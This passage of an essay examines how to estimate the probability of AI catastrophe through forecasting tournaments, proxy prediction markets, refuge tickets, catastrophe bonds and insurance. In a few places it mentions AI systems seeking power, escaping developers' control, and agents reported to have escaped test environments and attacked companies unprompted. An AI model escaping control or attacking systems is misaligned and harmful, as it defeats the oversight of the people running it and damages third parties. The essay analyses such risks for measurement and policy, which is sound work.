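The distortion is worst for rare events. Someone who believes an event is 1% likely, and expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time whether or not it happened, should forecast a 10.8% chance that the panel says it happened.

The institute corrected its wording. Its researchers defended the question, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI progressed, so the panel's vote gives the researchers something to score. They also said they trust the panel more than any one member. These are good reasons to ask what the panel will say, but not to drop the direct question. titotal suggests asking both.

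### What Metaculus asks of its forecasters

Metaculus still scores its extinction questions by outcome and relies on users' good will. The person who wrote its long-running question on human extinction by 2100 concedes that points won't be worth much after an extinction, but asks users to predict in good faith anyway. Manifold leaves it to whoever creates a market to deal with the problem.

As under the Brier score, honest forecasters lose more points for surviving the higher their credence in extinction. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 2% scores 0.02 less under the logarithmic rule than one who said zero, and a forecaster who said 50% scores 0.69 less. Points awarded in 2100 can't sway many users either way. Around the time of the tournament, Metaculus put the chance that AI would cut the human population by more than 10% by 2100 at about 4%, and the chance of extinction from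 AI at 1.9%. Both figures lie between the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and those of its experts.

### Numbers without a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt what track records can show, and they also object that forecasters have no sound basis for these probabilities. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash by counting crashes among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. An astronomer can use physics to calculate an asteroid's path. But there are no past AI takeovers to count, and nobody has a tested theory for calculating the odds of one. On this view, the probabilities are personal judgements that look like measurements.

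Published estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, and James Fodor put the chance of extinction over the same period at 0.0005%. Their definitions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a 20,000-fold difference.

One reply is to break the question into steps that evidence can inform. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the risk from AI systems that seek power, estimated a 65% chance that developers will be able to build such systems by 2070 and an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them. He put the chance that safe versions will be much harder to build at 40%, and the chance that some systems will then seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage at 65%. Multiplying these gives about 14%. The steps make it easier to see where people disagree, and the early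 ones are becoming testable. But lowering every estimate by ten percentage points would reduce the product to 6%, and raising every estimate by ten points would increase it to 25%. Carlsmith's 5% estimate for an existential catastrophe depends on further steps with even less evidence behind them.

Skilled forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance, even though these, like AI catastrophe, rarely have a clean reference class. But they learned to do so from outcomes, and no outcome will settle the forecasts discussed here. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, defend scoring people on each other's judgements as a supplement to scoring on outcomes. They argue that the work would be worth doing even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, so their defence doesn't depend on the forecasts for 2100 being right.

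Decisions may also depend less on the exact probability than the debate suggests. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risk, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction differed eightfold. Even without a reference class, a probability can show what informed people think and where they disagree. But a regulator who needs to know whether the risk is 0.4% or 3% should not expect either group's median to settle the question.

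### When the whole group is wrong

Paying at once removes the effect of w only if the payment comes before the danger, which may not happen when a panel will settle the question in 2030. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, including 5 percentage points for cases where it ends in extinction before the panel votes, has reason to treat it as only 20 ÷ 95, or 21%, likely.

When forecasters are paid early, the result depends on whose answers serve as the target. A forecaster in 2022 who cared only about the prize would have answered about 2% for an AI catastrophe if the target was the superforecasters' median, and 12% if it was the experts'. An organiser who chooses forecasters by past score may have filtered out the worried ones, and the reciprocal prize then rewards everyone else for matching those who remain. The truth serum and self-settling markets have the same problem,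 because both assume that people start from the same probabilities and treat a mistake in those probabilities as common knowledge.

The Olympiad question shows how reciprocal scoring can reward the less accurate forecast. If the organisers had scored it against the superforecasters' 2.3%, a forecaster who gave AI a 30% chance of gold would have had a squared error of 0.077, and one who gave it 3% would have had an error of 0.00005 and won the prize. AI did win gold, so when scored on the outcome, the first forecaster's error was 0.49 and the second's was 0.94.

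Organisers can limit the damage by using several target groups known to disagree, and by asking people separately for their own probabilities, as the 2022 tournament did. They can also score the groups on related questions that resolve soon, and discount any that do badly. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to spot skilled forecasters before their questions resolve, and treat agreement with others as one measure alongside past accuracy and behaviour. Past accuracy can reveal a bias about how fast AI improves, but not one about whether AI would kill everyone.

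## Paying on events short of catastrophe

Forecasters who are paid for matching one another get their money in time, but their answers then depend on the group's opinion. The alternative is to pay on a real event that people can observe and survive, and to estimate the risk of catastrophe from that. Such a proxy event might be an AI system escaping its developer's control and doing serious damage.

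### From the proxy to the catastrophe

A standard rule of probability connects the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(proxy) × P(catastrophe given proxy) + P(no proxy) × P(catastrophe given no proxy).

Suppose a market puts the chance of a warning event at 20%. A catastrophe is 10% likely if the warning event happens and 1% likely if it doesn't. Then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

Trading tests only the 20%, because everybody can see whether the warning event happened and traders who misjudged it lose money. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will ever settle a contract on the 10% or the 1%, so both have to come from judgement.

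| Chance of the proxy | Catastrophe given proxy | Catastrophe given no proxy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 1% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Halving the market's figure lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe by 0.9 points. Increasing the chance of a catastrophe without warning from 1% to 2% raises the estimate by 0.8 points. A one-point error in a number that nobody scores can therefore matter almost as much as a ten-point error in the price. The price is most informative when a catastrophe is much more likely after the proxy event than without it, and it is useless if a catastrophe is equally likely either way.

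Extinction can also distort the price of the proxy. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives the example of an event with a 50% chance of happening. In a sixth of all futures, the event doesn't happen but losing the bet leaves the trader no worse off, so the trader should pay up to 60 cents for a Yes contract. The distortion is smaller if a catastrophe is less likely before settlement. In the earlier example of the warning event, if every catastrophe came before the exchange paid, Yes would pay in 18% of futures and No in 79.2%, so the price would be 18.5 cents. If the exchange paid Yes holders the day after the warning event, they could spend the money whatever followed, and the price would be 20.2 cents.

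People have proposed many kinds of proxy. Four questions help in judging them:

- Can the winner use the payment, because it comes before the catastrophe or in spite of it?
- Is the value of a dollar at that point known?
- Can anyone check how strongly the event is linked to catastrophe?
- Does the contract reward somebody for causing the event or hiding it?

### Warning events

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without being told to, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Nobody reported any damage. A contract on an AI system escaping and attacking a company would already have paid out, so a useful contract needs a higher threshold, such as a billion dollars of damage or a thousand deaths.

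A higher threshold makes prices harder to interpret, because the value of money is hardest to estimate after the events most closely connected to catastrophe. After an incident that does little harm, a dollar is worth what it was before, so w is close to 1 and a price of 20 cents implies a credence of roughly 20%. If the warning event is the collapse of a power grid, w might be 3, and the same price would imply a credence of 7.7%.

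An exchange could list contracts at several thresholds. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if AI causes at least 10, 1,000 or 100,000 deaths trade at 30, 6 and 1.2 cents. The implied probability then falls to a fifth with each hundredfold increase in deaths, and extending that pattern to eight billion deaths gives about 0.02%. Later events can test the prices at the lower thresholds but not the estimate for eight billion. The extrapolation fails if AI disasters are either minor or total, just as curves fitted to ordinary recessions missed the economic losses of the world wars.

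Warning events are also the proxy most open to abuse. Someone who buys a million Yes shares at 10 cents makes $900,000 if the event happens, and weakening the security of a test environment might cost far less. An employee who learns of an incident early can buy Yes before the public hears about it, and a company whose staff hold No has another reason not to disclose it. A cap on each trader's holdings reduces these temptations, but also the reward for being well informed.

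### Near misses

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong describes a problem with bets on catastrophe that would remain even if some people survived. People who overestimate the risk gradually lose money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens, which is also the only time bettors who rightly fear it make money. He suggests markets in near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or the rate of nuclear and biotech accidents. People survive these events, and the events recur, so traders who underestimate the risk lose money as well as those who overestimate it.

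Forecasts of events that recur can be tested much sooner. If near misses happen about once every five years, a decade brings two on average. Under a forecast of a 2% chance each year, two or more in a decade would happen less than 2% of the time, so a decade with two near misses would discredit that forecast. Rejecting a forecast of a 2% yearly chance of the catastrophe itself takes about 148 years without one.

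To estimate the risk of catastrophe, forecasters have to multiply the frequency of near misses by the chance that such an incident becomes a catastrophe. With one incident every five years, the yearly risk is 0.2% if one in a hundred would become a catastrophe, and 2% if one in ten would. A rise in reported near misses could mean either more danger or better reporting.

Lawyers face the same difficulty in defining a near miss. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes holding AI developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", a category that includes events that easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Whoever rules on whether an event qualifies has to estimate the missing probability of catastrophe given that event. Traders in a near-miss contract with the same wording would be betting partly on that person's estimate.

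The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes expanding punitive damages so that courts charge a company for the catastrophe its near miss might have become, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If an incident had one chance in 10,000 of causing a trillion dollars of damage, the company would owe $100 million, however little harm the incident did. Courts would have to estimate that chance, and the company would pay while money still has its normal value. The proposal also gives companies a strong reason to hide incidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, companies already bury forensic findings for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

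### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson looks for an asset that stays valuable as close as possible to the end of the world, and proposes tickets to a shelter. He imagines a mine stocked with food and power, whose residents include forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs. A ticket gives its owner one of the amateur places for a set period. Because the owner gets shelter rather than money, the ticket can be worth buying even if a catastrophe makes money useless.

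Ticket prices also depend on interest rates and on how rich people are. *Compare Refuge, Resort* deals with this by pairing each refuge with an equally plain resort that offers no protection, and measuring danger by how many resort tickets trade for one refuge ticket. Hanson estimates that a shelter for 36 people would cost $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year over four years, and he expects someone to subsidise it.

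An example shows what the ratio measures. Say a week at the resort is worth $700, and people will pay $1 to reduce their risk of dying by one in ten million. There is one chance in 10,000 of a disaster that week, and being in the refuge raises the chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. The protection is then worth

0.0001 × 0.5 × $10 million = $500,

so a refuge ticket is worth $1,200, or 1.7 resort tickets. A disaster ten times as likely, in which the refuge helps a tenth as much, would give the same ratio. If an AI system could find and kill the people in the refuge too, the tickets would trade one for one however likely people thought that was.

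Hanson also suggests tickets that are valid only if some other event has happened. Unlike the other designs, these could show how much more likely a disaster is after a warning event. Suppose one refuge ticket costs 1.7 resort tickets if a warning event has occurred and 1.07 if it hasn't. The premium for protection is then 0.7 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. If the refuge works equally well in both cases, a disaster must be ten times as likely after a warning event, which is the ratio between the 10% and the 1% in the first example. The ticket prices don't show how likely a disaster is in either case.

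A commenter on *Refuge Markets* objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied in a later post that prices stay useful if the refuge has a substantial chance of honouring its tickets, and that comparisons go wrong only if this chance differs between cases. That is a reasonable answer for comparing two climate policies, but a weaker one for AI warning events, because confiscation seems more likely after such an event than in quiet times. Prices would then make the event look less dangerous than it is.

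### Betting on a moratorium

Under a 2026 proposal, people who fear an AI disaster would bet that governments will prevent it, for example by passing a moratorium on new data centres, rather than bet on the disaster itself. They would win money if the moratorium passes, when they expect to live to spend it, and lose money if it fails, when they may not have long to spend it anyway.

Take someone who thinks a moratorium is 25% likely, and expects to live to spend the winnings in 95% of futures with one and 70% of futures without. Yes is worth

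0.25 × 0.95 ÷ (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.70) = 31 cents.

Someone who thinks the moratorium is just as likely but isn't worried about AI would pay 25 cents. The two can trade at 28 cents, and both will think they got a good deal.

The bet is sensible for the worried trader, but it is a poor measure of their worry. An observer sees only a trade at 28 cents, which could equally reflect disagreement about politics. Even an observer who knew the trader's honest forecast of the moratorium could recover only the ratio of the two survival rates, 95 to 70, because other pairs with the same ratio give the same price. If most traders are worried, the price will also make the moratorium look likelier than they think it is.

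The value of the winnings is uncertain too. Good policy might lead to safe AI and so much abundance that extra money hardly matters. A trader who wants to spend the winnings on reducing the risk may need them most when a decent policy narrowly fails. A Yes holder gains from campaigning for the moratorium, but money bet on Yes also rewards anyone who takes the other side and helps to block it.

### Catastrophe bonds

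Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using them for AI. Investors' money goes into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The AI developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, and if a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to cover the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, it can still be paid out after any disaster that leaves the assets and the legal system intact.

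The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a markup of four to six times that loss, so the coupon would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their coupons would support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

Part of that markup arises because a disaster that triggers the bond would probably also sink AI shares, so investors would lose on the bond when they could least afford it. If the disaster made a dollar worth 3.2 times as much to them, as in Chen's example of a household whose consumption falls by a quarter, a 2% chance of losing the whole investment would justify a coupon of about 6%. The rest of the 10% to 14% would compensate investors for uncertainty. It is therefore hard to infer the expected loss from the coupon. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 2% if the markup is five times the loss and 4% if it is twice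 the loss, and neither figure includes the risk of extinction.

AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would be a sign the risk was higher than developers assumed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues are more doubtful about learning from the price, because AI companies know far more than investors do and somebody would still have to assess the risk at great expense before issuing a bond. Their objection seems stronger, since investors would avoid a bond they couldn't understand even if the risk were tiny.

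The event that triggers payment also matters. A court ruling is accurate but slow, and the court may blame someone else. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick to settle and closest to an ordinary proxy contract. Paying when total AI losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids arguments over who caused what, but weakens each company's incentive to be careful.

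### What insurers charge for and exclude

Ordinary insurance already covers some AI failures. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Armilla raised its liability cover to $25 million in January 2026, AIUC offers $50 million, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. None of the products covers a failure at one AI provider that causes losses for many policyholders at once.

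Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. Since January 2026, standard forms from the insurance data company Verisk have let American insurers exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, most of the exposure is in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so nobody has priced it.

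These premiums reveal almost nothing about catastrophe. An insurer with a $25 million limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $100 million or $10 trillion. Insurers also have little experience on which to base their prices. In October 2026, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An insurer excludes a risk because it can't price it or doesn't want it, which doesn't mean it thinks the risk is likely.

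Insurance sold in layers would be more informative. Dividing the price of a policy that pays only for the part of a loss between $10 billion and $11 billion by $1 billion gives roughly the risk-neutral probability of a loss that large. American nuclear plants are covered in layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A similar scheme for AI would price the lower layers, but the worst disasters would fall in the government's layer, which has no market price.

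Who sells the insurance also matters, because a premium that a company pays to its own subsidiary reflects the company's own estimate of its risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophic harms, and warns that they would insure themselves if they could use insurers they own.

Trout also proposes that the government indemnify developers for a fee. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), the fee depends on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers. The experts' payments are set using the Bayesian truth serum. They would be paid before any catastrophe, so w wouldn't distort their answers. But the developers would save money by giving low estimates, so the survey payments would need to outweigh those savings.

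### Scenarios for underwriters

Every method so far needs someone to name the event in advance. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry more about disasters nobody has thought of. They propose that an agency write a detailed story of a possible catastrophe and send it to insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result, and writes another story. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They contrast this approach with prediction markets, whose questions tend to be vague.

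The US Treasury already runs part of such a process for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the 2026 exercise, a scenario in which terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest relevant insurers must estimate what they would lose, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be cheap. The Treasury asks only about losses, however, so an AI version would also need to ask how likely the event is.

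If underwriters gave forty separate AI scenarios a chance of one in 10,000 a year each, the total would be 0.4% a year. If the scenarios don't overlap and the estimates are right, this is a lower limit, because some disasters will not be among the forty. *Dark Speculation* concedes that, without an observed catastrophe, the estimates can't be checked against reality. Its mathematics treats underwriters' errors as noise that averages out to zero. If underwriters all share the same mistaken view of AI, further rounds will make them more confident in the wrong answer.

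The exercise doesn't pay insurers according to the outcome, so it gives nobody a reason to cause a disaster, and w doesn't affect the answers directly. The agency should still ask for probabilities without the safety margin that underwriters add to premiums, and keep in mind that insurers who want the government to cover the largest losses have a reason to overstate them.

### A procedure that combines the methods

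Someone who wants a number for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 could proceed as follows.

1. List a contract on a warning event, for example that by the end of 2030 an AI system acting against its operators' instructions causes at least $1 billion of damage. An independent body confirms the event, and the exchange pays within a month. To discourage fraud, the exchange limits each trader's holdings and bars developers' staff from trading. To avoid a band of uninformative prices, it pays interest on the money it holds.
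2. Convert the price to a credence, using a range for w. Suppose the contract costs 20 cents. A billion dollars of damage would barely affect most people, but AI shares might fall, so let w be between 1 and 2. The credence is then between 11% and 20%, or 14% if w is 1.5.
3. Give two separate panels the underwriters' scenarios, and ask for the chance of catastrophe with and without the warning event. Reciprocal scoring can pay them at once. Ask for their own probabilities as well, so that a difference between the two sets of answers is visible. Suppose they say 5% to 20% with the event and 0.3% to 2% without it, with middle values of 10% and 1%.
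4. Put the numbers into the formula and change one at a time.

The middle values give a 2.3% chance of catastrophe.

| Input that changes | Its range | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money (w) | 2 to 1 | 2.0% to 2.8% |
| Catastrophe given the warning event | 5% to 20% | 1.6% to 3.7% |
| Catastrophe given no warning event | 0.3% to 2% | 1.7% to 3.1% |
| All three together | | 0.8% to 5.6% |

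The last row gives the answer. The value of money contributes the least uncertainty here, because the contract pays on an event after which life goes on much as before. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the panels' two judgements.

The organisers can test part of those judgements by asking the panels about observable consequences, such as whether, if the warning event happens, a second will follow within a year, and whether the developer will regain control of the system within a month. A panel that does badly on these questions deserves less weight on catastrophe, though doing well shows only that it understands the early steps.

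When the contract settles, the estimate becomes 5% to 20% if the warning event has happened and 0.3% to 2% if it hasn't. The organisers should then ask the panels again, because the details of a real incident, or how close the world came to one, may change their estimates.
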